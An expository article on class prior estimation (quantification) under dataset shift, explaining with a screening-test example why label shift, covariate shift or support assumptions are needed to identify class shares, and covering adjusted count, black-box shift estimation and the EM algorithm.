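# Class prior estimation under dataset shift: why it needs invariance assumptions

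## Estimating class shares in unlabelled data

Class prior estimation is the task of estimating what share of a population belongs to each of several classes when the data include some characteristics of its members but not their classes. The link between characteristics and classes has to come from a second population, for which both are recorded. For example, a health ministry might have test results for a whole district and want to know what proportion of the district is ill, but know how the test behaves only from a hospital study in another region. The ministry needs only this proportion, not a diagnosis for any particular person.

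"Class share", "prevalence" and "class prior" all mean the proportion of a population that belongs to a class. Estimating this proportion has different names in different fields. Epidemiologists call it prevalence estimation. Machine learning researchers usually call it *quantification*, a term Forman (2005) introduced in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification* for estimating how many positives a data set contains rather than identifying each one. Other names are class distribution estimation, class prevalence estimation and learning to quantify. Tasche (2017), in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, dates the first solutions to 1966 at the latest, well before the term quantification.

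Perhaps the most consequential application is estimating the fraction of deaths due to each cause, which planners want to know. Many low- and middle-income countries lack complete registration of deaths, the problem that motivates *Bayesian Federated Cause-of-Death Classification and Quantification Under Distribution Shift* (2025). Health services there rely on *verbal autopsies*, in which an interviewer asks the people who cared for the deceased about symptoms and an algorithm assigns a cause. *VA-Calibration* (Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) uses such records from Mozambique, with newborn deaths grouped into six broad causes and deaths of older children under five into nine.

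Much recent work counts kinds of text or behaviour instead. In *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) ask what share of sentences in news articles and party manifestos appeals to each of 19 human values, such as security or achievement. In *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation*, Tessa, Moreo and colleagues (2025) estimate how many of about 16,800 Reddit users became more or less active, or more or less toxic, after the platform's mass ban of 2020. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) applies the same methods to road accident records. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) estimates the share of machine-written papers on a preprint server and corrects its figures with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect disease tests.

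### Source and target

Call the observable characteristics the *features*, X, and the class Y. The *source distribution* P is the joint distribution of X and Y in the population that supplied the labelled data: it gives the probability of every combination of features and class. The *target distribution* Q is the joint distribution in the new population. Researchers see only one part of Q, the *feature distribution* Q(X), which ignores the classes. They want another part, the class shares Q(Y). Any difference between P and Q counts as *dataset shift*. (Machine learning papers often say "training" and "test" where this terminology has "source" and "target".)

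González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) point out in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* that without dataset shift, one could report the source's class shares for the target, because the two would be the same. Anyone who tracks a class share over time, or compares it between places, already suspects that it varies.

A small example illustrates the remaining definitions. A screening test gives a positive or negative result for people who are either ill or healthy. Doctors have established who is ill in the source population, and the share is 20%. The test is positive there for 80% of the ill (its *true positive rate*) and 10% of the healthy (its *false positive rate*). So 16% of the source population are ill and test positive, 4% are ill and test negative, 8% are healthy and test positive, and 72% are healthy and test negative. In the target population, 45% of people test positive, compared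 with 24% in the source. Only test results are known for the target population, and the task is to estimate what share of it is ill.

The test result is the only feature in this example. Real applications have thousands of features, such as words or symptoms, but a classifier reduces them to a predicted label, which is itself a feature with a few possible values. The example is therefore more general than it might seem.

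The *class-conditional feature distribution* is the distribution of the features among the members of one class. Among the ill in the source, for example, 80% test positive and 20% test negative. The *posterior* is the probability of a class given the features. In the source, 24% of people test positive and 16% are ill and test positive, so the posterior probability of illness after a positive result is 16/24, or two thirds. After a negative result it is 4/76, or about 5%.

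Either kind of conditional distribution is enough to rebuild the joint distribution, given the right partner:

| Class and result | Joint probability in the source | Class share × class-conditional: P(Y) · P(X given Y) | Feature distribution × posterior: P(X) · P(Y given X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, positive | 0.16 | 0.20 × 0.80 | 0.24 × 2/3 |
| Ill, negative | 0.04 | 0.20 × 0.20 | 0.76 × 1/19 |
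| Healthy, positive | 0.08 | 0.80 × 0.10 | 0.24 × 1/3 |
| Healthy, negative | 0.72 | 0.80 × 0.90 | 0.76 × 18/19 |

Within the source population, the choice between the two products makes no difference, since both give the same four numbers. It matters when P and Q differ, because a researcher then has to specify what is the same in both populations. *Label shift* is the assumption that the class-conditional feature distributions are the same, so the test is positive for 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy in the target as well. *Covariate shift* is the assumption that the posteriors are the same, so two thirds of those who test positive in the target are ill, as in the source.

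Nearly everything written about the problem also tacitly assumes the *support condition*, or absolute continuity, which requires that every combination of features and class that occurs in the target can also occur in the source. Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, writes it in terms of densities: wherever the target density q(x, y) is above zero, the source density p(x, y) must be above zero as well. The screening example meets the condition, since all four combinations occur in the source. It would fail if the test had never given a false positive in the source but reacted, in the target, to some harmless infection that the source population did not have. The labelled data would then contain no healthy people who test positive. The condition would fail even though both classes and both test results occur in the source, because it applies to combinations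 of class and result.

### Counting the positives

The obvious method, *classify and count*, is to train a classifier on the labelled source data, apply it to every member of the target population, and report the proportion it puts in the class. In the screening example, the test serves as the classifier, and the method gives an estimate of 0.45.

That figure equals the share of ill people only if the false positives (healthy people who test positive) are exactly as numerous as the false negatives (ill people who test negative). They are not equally numerous even in the source, where they make up 8% and 4% of the population, so that counting positives gives 24% instead of 20%. To see what happens elsewhere, suppose for the sake of argument that the test errs at the same rates in every population, and write s for the share of ill people. Then

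proportion positive = 0.80 · s + 0.10 · (1 − s) = 0.10 + 0.70 · s,

and this is equal to s only when s is one third. Below a third the count is too high. Above it the count is too low: a population with 60% ill would show 52% positive. On this supposition, then, 45% is certainly the wrong answer to the question about the target. Drop the supposition, and 45% might be right or might be far off in either direction, and the count itself gives no hint which.

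A more accurate classifier does not necessarily give a better estimate of class shares. When one third of a population is ill, the test above gives exactly the right share of positive results because its false positives and false negatives cancel out. Cutting its false positive rate from 10% to 5% means fewer people are misclassified, but the share of positive results falls to 30% because false negatives now outnumber false positives. The estimate is right when the two kinds of error balance, and high accuracy ensures this only approximately, when there are hardly any errors left.

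Setting a classifier's threshold so that its errors cancel in the source population does not make them cancel in a population with different class shares. For example, a test with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% gives positive results for exactly 20% of a source population in which 20% are ill, but for only 50% of a population in which 60% are ill. Forman rightly calls this approach "ill-conceived", since the right threshold depends on the class shares one is trying to estimate.

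Forman's experiments support this. On 21 text classification tasks, he trained classifiers with different numbers of positive and negative examples and applied them to collections in which between 5% and 95% of the documents were positive. One classifier reached nearly 90% on the F-measure, a standard score that penalises both missed and false positives, but its counts were still wrong whenever the collection departed from the even mix used in training. For a collection with 20% positives, more training data did not bring the counts closer to 20%. Matching the training mix to the collection would not have fixed the method either, because classify and count did best there when around 30% of the training examples were positive.

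Yeste and Rosso found much the same two decades later. Their classifier found 39% fewer appeals to human values than expert annotators had at its default threshold, and 28% more at the threshold that maximised its classification score. They then set the thresholds so that, on a set of annotated documents, the classifier marked each value exactly as often as the annotators. That brought the total for a similar collection to within 1% of the truth, with no change in the classification score. The totals for single languages remained wrong, because the errors cancelled only in the mixture for which the thresholds had been set.

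They also give an example of how a nearly correct total can hide the failure. Suppose a value appears in 14% of manifesto sentences and 6% of news sentences, and the classifier finds half of the true cases while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It will then mark 11.3% of manifesto sentences and 7.7% of news sentences. The average, 9.5%, is close to the true 10%, but the difference between manifestos and news, which a political scientist would want to know, has shrunk from 8 points to 3.6.

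### Identification and estimation

More data of the same kind can improve the *estimation* of class shares, which is how closely they can be approximated from the data at hand, but it can't solve a problem of *identification*, where even infinite data wouldn't determine the shares.

If the 45% in the screening example came from 1,000 people, its 95% margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. With 100,000 people, the margin would fall to 0.3 points. But this margin applies to the proportion who test positive, and the share who are ill may lie well outside it. Pramanik and colleagues warn of the same problem with verbal autopsies. As the number of recorded deaths grows, the raw cause fractions become very precise, but the precision is misleading because it leaves out the algorithm's mistakes. Their correction uses deaths for which tissue samples have also established the cause, and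 it increases the stated uncertainty. It assumes that the algorithm errs in the new population as it did among those deaths. They say this assumption cannot be verified directly, and interviewing more families would not test it.

*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) compares two earlier studies that estimated the share of early-2024 computer science abstracts written with a language model. One estimated 35% and the other 18%. Both studies prompted language models to produce sample texts, measured how often certain words appeared in them, and looked for the mixture of human and machine writing that best fitted the abstracts. Holzwarth and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of prompts and models. If that is right, collecting more abstracts would have made each estimate more precise without bringing the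 two closer together.

Their own approach shows where the missing information sits. Treat the appearance of a telltale word in a paper as a positive test result. The proportion of papers with the word is then

q = (1 − β) · h + β · m,

where β is the share of papers written with a language model, h is how often the word appears in human writing and m is how often it appears in the rest. This is the screening formula again, with h as the false positive rate and m as the true positive rate. Papers from before 2023 give a trend for h. Nothing in the data gives m. Holzwarth and colleagues get round this by looking for large sets of words, at least one of which turns up in nearly every paper, so that m must be close to 1, and arrive at 89% for the full texts of biomedical papers in December 2025. They describe the method as "assumption-free". That seems too strong, since they also say that the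 estimate hinges on human vocabulary having kept to its pre-2023 trend, and papers from 2025 without author labels cannot show whether it did.

An estimator is *Fisher consistent* if it would return exactly the right answer when given the whole population instead of a sample. Tasche argues that a method for estimating class shares should at least have this property, and he shows that a method can have it under one kind of dataset shift and lose it under another. Classify and count is almost never Fisher consistent. In the screening example, with the error rates held fixed, it returns the right answer only when the true share is one third.

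Invariance assumptions such as label shift and covariate shift concern identification, so the argument about them treats the source distribution P and the target feature distribution Q(X) as known exactly. Tasche's 2023 paper makes the same idealisation by supposing both samples large enough, "if not infinite". In the screening example, this means treating the four source probabilities and the 45% as exact. If perfect knowledge of P and Q(X) cannot determine the class shares, no real sample can either. The number of people who are ill does remain undetermined even with this knowledge. Tasche calls the general problem ill-posed because different joint distributions, with different class shares, can match the observed features perfectly.

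## Why the feature distribution does not determine the class shares

The proof is short. Take two classes, ill and healthy, and hold the target's feature distribution Q(X) fixed. Choose any function η(x) whose values lie between 0 and 1 (η is the Greek letter eta), and let it be the posterior in the target, so that a fraction η(x) of the people with features x are ill. This gives

Q(x, ill) = Q(x) · η(x)

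Q(x, healthy) = Q(x) · (1 − η(x)).

Let η be any function of the features with values between 0 and 1. For each x, give the positive class probability Q(x) · η(x) and the negative class probability Q(x) · (1 − η(x)). Neither number is negative, and the two add up to Q(x), so this is a valid joint distribution with exactly the feature distribution that researchers observe. Its positive class share is the average of η over the target population, which is the sum of Q(x) · η(x) over all x (an integral if the features are continuous). If η is 0.3 for everyone, the share is 0.3, and the same holds for any other constant from 0 to 1. Every class share from 0 to 1 is therefore consistent with the observed features.

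In the screening example there are only two possible results, so η consists of two numbers: a, the fraction of ill people among those who test positive, and b, the fraction among those who test negative. Since 45% of the target population test positive,

share of ill people = 0.45a + 0.55b,

and a and b can each be anything from 0 to 1.

A constant η would make the test worthless in the target, which is implausible for a test that works well in the source. But less artificial choices of η also leave the class shares undetermined. Suppose about 45% of people test positive in each of two districts. In the first, a harmless infection triggers the test. Only 9% of people are ill, and all of them test positive, along with another 36% who are healthy. In the second, 89% of people are ill with a new strain that the test detects only about half the time, and no healthy people test positive.

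| | Source | Harmless infection | New strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, positive | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Ill, negative | 0.04 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Healthy, positive | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Healthy, negative | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| All positive results | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| All ill people | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.89 |

The ministry has the source column and the 0.45. It would have exactly the same information in either district.

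Recording more features doesn't help. If the ministry also recorded age, temperature and a hundred symptoms, η would become a function of all of these, and the same proof would apply. A better classifier doesn't help either, because its output is computed from the features and adds no information. With more than two classes, one chooses a nonnegative function for each class so that the functions sum to 1 at every x, and such functions can produce any combination of class shares.

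The proof does not use the source distribution P. Labelled source data can still be relevant, but only with an added assumption. If a test caught 80% of the ill in the hospital study, we can conclude that it is unlikely to catch only half of them in the district if we assume that it behaves similarly in both places. That assumption may be right, but it concerns the joint distribution of features and labels in the target, where the ministry sees only the features. *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (Tasche, 2026) states more generally that without some assumption about the shift, meaningful prediction of the target's labels, or even of their distribution, "is not feasible".

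### What the support condition leaves open

The proof allowed any joint distribution. The support condition, the mildest restriction in common use, excludes those that give positive probability to combinations of features and class that never occur in the source.

Suppose that some features occur in the source only among healthy people, so that their source posterior of illness is 0. Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, derives that their target posterior must also be 0. By the same reasoning, features that occur in the source only among ill people must have a target posterior of 1. For features that occur in the source among both ill and healthy people, η remains free.

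The smallest possible share of ill people comes from setting η to 0 wherever it is free, and the largest from setting it to 1. A constant in between gives every intermediate value. So the class shares that remain possible are exactly those in the range

Q(features seen only with the class in the source) ≤ class share ≤ 1 − Q(features never seen with the class in the source),

where "seen" means having a probability above zero in the source. The same formula holds for each class when there are more than two.

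For example, a test might have three outcomes: a strong reaction, a faint reaction or no reaction. In the source, only ill people react strongly, only healthy people show no reaction, and some people in both groups react faintly. If 25% of the target population react strongly, 35% react faintly and 40% don't react, then between 25% and 60% are ill. The range is 35 percentage points wide because 35% of the target population have the ambiguous result.

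In the original screening example, every result is ambiguous because each class includes both positive and negative results in the source. The support condition therefore leaves the limits on the class share at 0 and 1, and both imagined districts satisfy it.

A slightly ambiguous result leaves the target posterior as unconstrained as an evenly split one. If 999 of every 1,000 people with a strong reaction in the source are ill and one is healthy, the target posterior for a strong reaction can still be anything from 0 to 1. So if the only feature is the predicted label of a classifier that is right 99.9% of the time in the source, the target class share can also be anything from 0 to 1, provided the classifier makes errors in both directions.

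The general result has one exception, which occurs when all the features in the target population are of a kind that determined the label perfectly in the source. The range then shrinks to a single point, and counting the positives gives the correct class shares. This requires the support condition but no further assumption, such as label shift or covariate shift.

But this exception depends entirely on the support condition, which is itself an assumption about the joint distribution. Suppose again that the test had never given a false positive in the source. Under the support condition, everyone who tests positive in the target would then have to be ill, so the share of people who are ill would have to be between 45% and 100%. In the district with the harmless infection, where the test does give false positives, the true share is 9%. The ministry could not detect this error from its unlabelled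 data, because such data can refute the support condition only if they include features that never occur in the source in either class.

Requiring the condition for features and labels jointly, rather than for the features alone, can make a very big difference to the class shares. A condition on the features alone never forces η to be 0 or 1, so it leaves every class share possible even when the source separates the classes perfectly. In his 2022 paper, Tasche wrote that the joint requirement is stronger than the usual one for the features alone, but that "in terms of interpretation there is no big difference". In his 2026 paper, he calls the condition "a rather strong assumption".

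The limits are also fragile in practice, because they depend on which combinations have a probability of exactly zero in the source, and no finite sample can establish that. Even if all 300 people who tested positive in the hospital study were ill, the true proportion of healthy people among positives could easily be half a per cent. Finding one healthy person who tested positive would move the lower limit from 45% to 0.

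### Why a larger sample does not help

Even exact knowledge of P and Q(X) does not determine the class shares, so samples from these distributions cannot determine them either. There is also a simple lower bound on the worst-case error of any method.

Consider two possible targets with the same feature distribution and with class shares p1 and p2. A researcher draws some labelled cases from the source and some unlabelled cases from the target, and computes an estimate T by any method whatever, including methods that involve chance. The samples have the same probability distribution whichever target is the real one, so T does too. Now wherever T happens to fall on the line between 0 and 1, its distance from p1 and its distance from p2 add up to at least the distance between p1 and p2. Averaging over all possible samples gives

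E|T − p1| + E|T − p2| ≥ |p1 − p2|,

where E stands for the expected value. The two expected errors cannot both be less than half of the right-hand side. Hence every method has an expected error of at least |p1 − p2|/2 in one target or the other. The sample sizes do not occur in the formula, so the limit is the same for a hundred cases as for a hundred million.

For the two districts, the limit is (0.89 − 0.09)/2, or 40 percentage points. Counting the positives in a large sample from either district gives 45%, which is 36 points too high in the district with the harmless infection and 44 points too low in the one with the new strain. Another method might be right about one district, but it would then be off by 80 points in the other.

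If every share from 0 to 1 is possible, the worst-case expected error of any method is at least 50 percentage points. Always answering 50%, without looking at the data, achieves this minimum, so the data can't reduce the worst-case error unless we make an assumption. In the example with strong and faint reactions, the support condition lets the data narrow the range of possible shares. The answer with the smallest worst-case error is then the middle of that range, 42.5%, which can't be wrong by more than 17.5 points.

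Confidence intervals have the same problem. Suppose a method produces an interval that contains the true class share at least 95% of the time, whichever district the data come from. Because the interval has the same distribution in both districts, it must contain each of the two true shares, 9% and 89%, in at least 95% of samples. It must therefore contain both, and be at least 80 points wide, in at least 90% of samples. An interval of plus or minus 3 points can achieve 95% coverage only under an assumption that excludes one of the districts.

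A Bayesian analysis would give a definite answer because it starts from a prior probability for each possible target. But the observed data are equally probable in the two districts, so the posterior odds between them equal the prior odds, however many people are tested. A ministry that initially thought the new strain twice as likely as the harmless infection would still think so after testing the entire population.

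The argument with two indistinguishable targets has many uses besides estimating class shares. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply it to classifiers that return several plausible labels at once, and work out how many labels from the target would remove the ambiguity.

### Counting the unknowns

Another way to see the problem is to write down everything that can differ between source and target and compare it with what researchers can observe. Tasche does this in 2022 by splitting up the ratio between the two joint distributions. Under the support condition, the ratio for a combination of features x and class i is

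q(x, i) / p(x, i) = rᵢ(x) · Q(class i) / P(class i).

The last factor is the change in the size of the class. The function rᵢ(x) measures change within the class, as the density of the features x among members of class i in the target divided by their density among members of class i in the source. For instance, if the fraction of ill patients with a fever is twice as large in the target as in the source, then rᵢ(x) is 2 for the class "ill" and the feature "feverish".

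Researchers cannot observe this ratio, because it involves the target's labels. They can observe the ratio for the features alone, w(x) = q(x)/p(x). Tasche shows that w(x) is the average of the joint ratios, weighted by the source posteriors:

w(x) = sum over all classes i of rᵢ(x) · Q(class i)/P(class i) · P(class i given x).

The left side is one known function. The right side contains the known source shares and source posteriors, but with k classes it also contains k unknown functions rᵢ and k − 1 unknown class shares (the last share follows from the others). Each rᵢ must average 1 over the members of its class in the source, or the target's class-conditional distribution would not add up to 1. These constraints remove a few degrees of freedom, but far too few to determine the class shares.

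For a positive result in the screening example, w is 0.45/0.24, or 1.875. The data determine this sum but not how much of it each class contributes. In the district with the harmless infection, the ill contribute 0.375 and the healthy contribute 1.5, while in the district with the new strain, the ill contribute all 1.875.

Because the test has only two results, the whole system boils down to one equation. Write t for the test's true positive rate in the target, f for its false positive rate there and s for the share of ill people. Then

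0.45 = t · s + f · (1 − s).

This is the same formula we used to count positives, except that the rates 0.80 and 0.10 are now unknown, which leaves one equation with three unknowns, t, f and s. The harmless infection corresponds to t = 1, f ≈ 0.40 and s = 0.09, and the new strain to t ≈ 0.51, f = 0 and s = 0.89.

The decomposition shows that an invariance assumption has to eliminate the k unknown functions. Label shift does this by setting every rᵢ to 1, which leaves only the class shares unknown. Covariate shift does it by making the joint ratio the same for every class, so that it must equal w(x), which is known. The observed features don't help in choosing between the two assumptions.

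### In what sense the problem is ill-posed

Tasche calls the general problem "ill-posed", a term with a precise meaning in mathematics. In 1902 Jacques Hadamard called a problem well-posed if a solution exists, is unique, and changes continuously with the data, so that a slight error in the data causes only a slight error in the solution. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed.

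A solution always exists here, because every choice of η provides one, but it is not unique. (With the support condition added, no solution exists if the target contains features that never occur in the source.) Continuity is hardly relevant without a single solution to examine, though instability can become a separate problem once an assumption has made the class shares unique.

Many of the best-known ill-posed problems fail on continuity rather than uniqueness. When sharpening a blurred photograph, for example, there may be exactly one sharp picture that would produce the blurred one, but a trace of noise changes it beyond recognition. The usual remedy is regularisation, which means preferring solutions that are smooth, small or simple in some other way. Cleaner data reduce the need for it. Regularisation also produces a single answer when many solutions fit equally well, but then the answer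 depends on the preference however clean the data are. Tasche notes in his 2023 paper that assumptions can enter implicitly in this way, for instance through the choice of a formula for the distance between the source and target feature distributions. Choosing the class shares "closest" to the source in some sense means assuming that the true shares are close in that sense.

### Related results on classification and accuracy

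Two well-known papers prove impossibility results in the same setting, with labelled data from the source and unlabelled data from the target. Their results concern quantities other than class shares, so the proof above is still needed. People sometimes cite the papers as if the results also covered class shares.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, study when one can learn a good classifier for the target, a task known as *domain adaptation*. They compare three assumptions: covariate shift, similarity of the two feature distributions (by a measure tailored to the classifiers under consideration), and the existence of one such classifier with low error in both populations. Earlier work had shown that the last two together are enough. Ben-David and colleagues prove that covariate shift cannot replace either of them. If only covariate shift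 and one of the other two assumptions hold, then for every learning method and sample size there is a target on which, with probability at least one half, the method's error rate is at least one half.

Their construction uses points spaced at tiny, equal distances along a line. The source population occupies the odd-numbered points, and all its members are healthy. The target population occupies the even-numbered points, so at a coarse scale the two feature distributions are almost the same. In one version of the target everyone is ill, and in the other everyone is healthy. Covariate shift holds trivially in both versions, because no point belongs to both populations and so there are no posteriors to compare. By the same argument as for the two districts, any classifier's error rates in the two versions add up to exactly 1.

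The class shares in the two versions are 1 and 0, so they cannot be estimated either. Covariate shift therefore needs the support condition, or at least its version for the features alone, to determine anything. Ben-David and colleagues remark that giving the missing points a very small weight in the source would formally satisfy the condition. Under covariate shift, exact knowledge of the source would then reveal the labels in the target. But a sample of ordinary size would still contain hardly any of those points, and the problem would change from identification to estimation.

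Class shares can be identifiable even when nobody can learn a classifier, so a proof that classification is impossible does not imply that the shares cannot be found. Suppose half of the target population test positive, and the people who test positive are either exactly the ill or exactly the healthy. A classifier that is perfect in one case is wrong about everybody in the other, but the share of ill people is 50% in both. Class shares are identifiable whenever all the posteriors that remain possible have the same average, which is a weaker condition than classification requires. Ben-David and colleagues also show only that particular pairs of assumptions are too weak for learning a classifier, whereas the proof for class shares starts with no assumptions.

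In the same paper, Ben-David and colleagues show that using unlabelled target data can do harm. A popular technique gives more weight to source cases that resemble the target. They describe two tasks with identical source distributions and identical target features, where reweighting moves the error rate towards 0 in one task and towards 1 in the other. Ignoring the target data has the opposite effect in each.

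*Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) argues that theories based on the distance between distributions are too pessimistic, because many models work well on targets quite unlike their training data and these theories rarely guarantee it. The paper assumes that the learner has a list of ways to simplify the features, and that at least one of them makes the source and target alike enough for the same classifier to work in both. In its simplest example, the list has two entries: keep only a point's horizontal position, or keep only its vertical position. Sometimes the labelled source data are enough to identify the right one. In other cases, unlabelled target data identify it, because only one of the two places target points near source points. There are also cases where both look equally good, and then no amount of unlabelled data will help.

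I would be a mistake to see this as a way round the result about class shares.

Without further assumptions, every target posterior η fits the unlabelled data, so the data cannot rule any out. Once an assumption has narrowed the candidates to a few, unlabelled data can eliminate some of them.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, ask how accurate an existing classifier is in the target. They show in Proposition 1 that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable if and only if the target posterior is. Anyone who knows the posterior can compute the accuracy. If the posterior is not identifiable, at least two different posteriors are possible. A classifier can then predict "healthy" wherever the first posterior gives illness a higher probability than the second does, and "ill" wherever it gives illness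 a lower one. This classifier makes more errors under the first posterior than under the second, so the data do not determine its accuracy.

As a corollary, no single method of estimating accuracy can work under every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that follows a different bell curve in each source class, while the target mixes the same two curves in different proportions. These observations fit both label shift and covariate shift, but the two assumptions imply different error rates. Garg and colleagues say the error rates differ for every classifier, which is slightly too strong. When the classes are equally common in the source, a classifier that cuts halfway between the two curves has the same error rate under both assumptions. Any other cutting point gives different error rates, and one such case is enough to prove the corollary.

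The accuracy of a trivial classifier that calls everyone ill is the share of people who are ill, so a method that could estimate the accuracy of any classifier would also give the class shares. Proposition 1 guarantees only that some classifier has an unidentifiable accuracy when the posterior is not unique. In the example where half the population test positive, the trivial classifier is not among them, so class shares need their own proof. Knowing the class shares does not determine a classifier's accuracy either. If the ministry learned that exactly 45% of the target population were ill, the test could be right about everyone, or about as few as 10% if all the ill people were among those who tested negative.

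Garg and colleagues prove that no method can work in general, but they also propose a method for estimating a classifier's error rate in the target. It sets a confidence threshold so that the proportion of source predictions below it equals the classifier's error rate in the source. It then reports the proportion of target predictions below the same threshold as the error rate in the target. On a range of image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, though they acknowledge that it must fail under some shifts. It works when the number of correct predictions it counts as errors equals the number of errors it counts as correct in the target, as in the source. Setting a classifier's threshold so that false positives and false negatives cancel relies on the same kind of balance. The benchmarks can show only that the balance held in populations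 whose labels were known.

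## Assuming that each class keeps its feature distribution

Under label shift, each class keeps its feature distribution and only the sizes of the classes can change:

Q(X given Y) = P(X given Y) for every class Y.

Other names for this assumption are prior probability shift, target shift and global drift.

Label shift is most plausible when the class causes the features. *Efficient Inference Under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Lee, Ma and Zhao, 2025) gives the examples of diseases that cause symptoms and objects that cause sensory observations. An epidemic changes how many people have a disease, but it need not change how often the disease causes a fever. But this causal direction doesn't guarantee that each class keeps its feature distribution. Ill people in a hospital study are probably sicker, on average, than ill people in a whole district, and many tests detect severe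 cases more easily. The true positive rate would then be lower in the district, even though illness causes the test result in both places.

If every class in the target also occurs in the source, label shift implies the support condition, because each target class can have the same features in both.

### Why the class shares become unique

Under label shift, the target's feature distribution is an average of the source's class-conditional distributions, weighted by the target's class shares. With k classes,

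Q(x) = q₁ · P(x given class 1) + … + qₖ · P(x given class k).

Statisticians call such an average a *mixture* and the distributions being averaged its *components*. The labelled source data supply the components, so the only unknowns are the weights q₁, …, qₖ, which are the class shares.

The weights are unique if the components are *linearly independent*. This means that a sum c₁ · P(x given class 1) + … + cₖ · P(x given class k) can be zero at every x only if all the numbers c₁, …, cₖ are zero. To prove uniqueness, suppose that two sets of class shares, q and q′, give the same feature distribution. Subtracting one mixture from the other gives

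(q₁ − q′₁) · P(x given class 1) + … + (qₖ − q′ₖ) · P(x given class k) = 0 for every x.

By linear independence every difference is zero, so q and q′ are the same.

The converse also holds if every class occurs in the target. Suppose that some numbers c₁, …, cₖ, not all zero, make the sum zero at every x. Adding up over all x shows that these numbers sum to zero. If t > 0 is small enough, adding tcᵢ to every share qᵢ gives new shares that are nonnegative, still add up to 1, and produce the same feature distribution.

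With two classes, the components are linearly independent as long as they differ somewhere. Even a test that is positive for 51% of ill people and 50% of healthy people would determine the share who are ill, if the distributions were known exactly. Three components can all differ and still be linearly dependent. Suppose a test is positive for 80% of people with an old strain, 45% of people with a new strain and 10% of healthy people. The results for the new strain are the same as those for an even mix of healthy people and people with the old strain. If 45% of a district test positive, everyone there might have the new strain, or half might have the old strain while the rest are healthy. No yes/no test can always determine the shares of three classes, because two possible results allow at most two linearly independent components.

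*Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2026) explicitly assumes linear independence. *Comments on Friedman's Method for Class Distribution Estimation* (Tasche, 2024) states without qualification that different class shares give different feature distributions. This is true for two classes whose feature distributions differ, but it can fail for three, as the example with the two strains shows.

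### Inverting the confusion matrix

Label shift removes two of the three unknowns in the screening equation. The source supplies the true positive rate t = 0.80 and the false positive rate f = 0.10, which leaves only the share of ill people s:

s = (proportion positive − f) / (t − f) = (0.45 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.50.

So half the target population is ill. Subtracting f removes the positives that would occur if everyone were healthy. We then divide because going from nobody ill to everybody ill raises the proportion of positives by only 70 percentage points, not 100.

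Tasche traces this correction back to a 1966 paper by Gart and Buck. It is also the formula of Rogan and Gladen, and Forman called it *adjusted count*. The version for many classes uses the *confusion matrix* C, whose entry in row j and column i is the probability that a classifier assigns class j to a member of class i. Lipton, Wang and Smola gave it the name *black-box shift estimation* in 2018, because it uses a classifier's output without looking inside. Kimura (2025), in *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry*, describes the procedure, which comes down to four steps:

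1. Train a classifier on labelled source data and leave it unchanged from then on.
2. Apply it to labelled source data that it has not seen, and estimate C from its predictions. (On its own training data it would make too few errors.)
3. Apply it to the target and record the proportion of predictions for each class. Call this list of proportions v.
4. Solve the linear equations C · q = v for the class shares q.

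In the screening example, the equations are

0.80 · s + 0.10 · (1 − s) = 0.45

0.20 · s + 0.90 · (1 − s) = 0.55,

and either of them gives s = 0.50.

The solution is unique if C is invertible. The classifier doesn't need to be accurate. A test that was positive for 10% of the ill and 80% of the healthy would work just as well. But reducing the features to a predicted label can lose information. A classifier that never predicts some rare class produces a row of zeros in C, so C has no inverse, even if the features distinguish that class from the others.

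As Tasche points out, any numerical function of the features, not just the predicted label, gives an equation of the same kind. The function's average in the target equals the average of its class means in the source, weighted by the target's class shares. For instance, the posterior can replace a yes/no prediction. With k classes, k − 1 suitable functions are enough, because the shares must also add up to 1.

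The formula can return impossible values. If only 5% of the target tested positive, the estimated share of ill people would be minus 7%. Under label shift, between 10% and 80% of any population must test positive, so a figure outside this range indicates sampling error or a false assumption.

### Maximum likelihood and the EM algorithm

*Maximum likelihood* chooses the class shares that make the observed target features most probable. It maximises the sum, over all members of the target sample, of

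log[q₁ · P(x given class 1) + … + qₖ · P(x given class k)].

The usual way to find the maximum is the *expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm*. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker popularised it for estimating class shares in 2002, though Peters and Coberly had studied the same algorithm in 1976. It uses the classifier's estimated posteriors, so researchers avoid the difficult task of modelling how thousands of features are distributed within each class.

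The algorithm starts from a guess at the target's class shares, normally the source shares p₁, …, pₖ. It then adjusts each person's posterior to the current guess q:

adjusted posterior of class i = (qᵢ/pᵢ) · P(class i given x) / [sum over all classes j of (qⱼ/pⱼ) · P(class j given x)].

The average of these adjusted posteriors over the target sample is the new guess:

new qᵢ = average over the target of the adjusted posterior of class i.

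These two steps alternate until the guess stops changing.

In the screening example, the first guess is 20%. The source posterior probability of illness is 2/3 after a positive result and 1/19 after a negative one, so the new guess is 0.45 · 2/3 + 0.55 · 1/19, or about 33%. (This is also the answer under covariate shift, which leaves the posteriors unchanged.) With 33% ill, the posteriors rise to about 80% and 10%, and their weighted average is 41%. The next rounds give 46%, 48% and 49%, and the guesses converge to 50%. With 50% ill, the posteriors are 0.40/0.45 and 0.10/0.55, and their weighted average is again 0.50.

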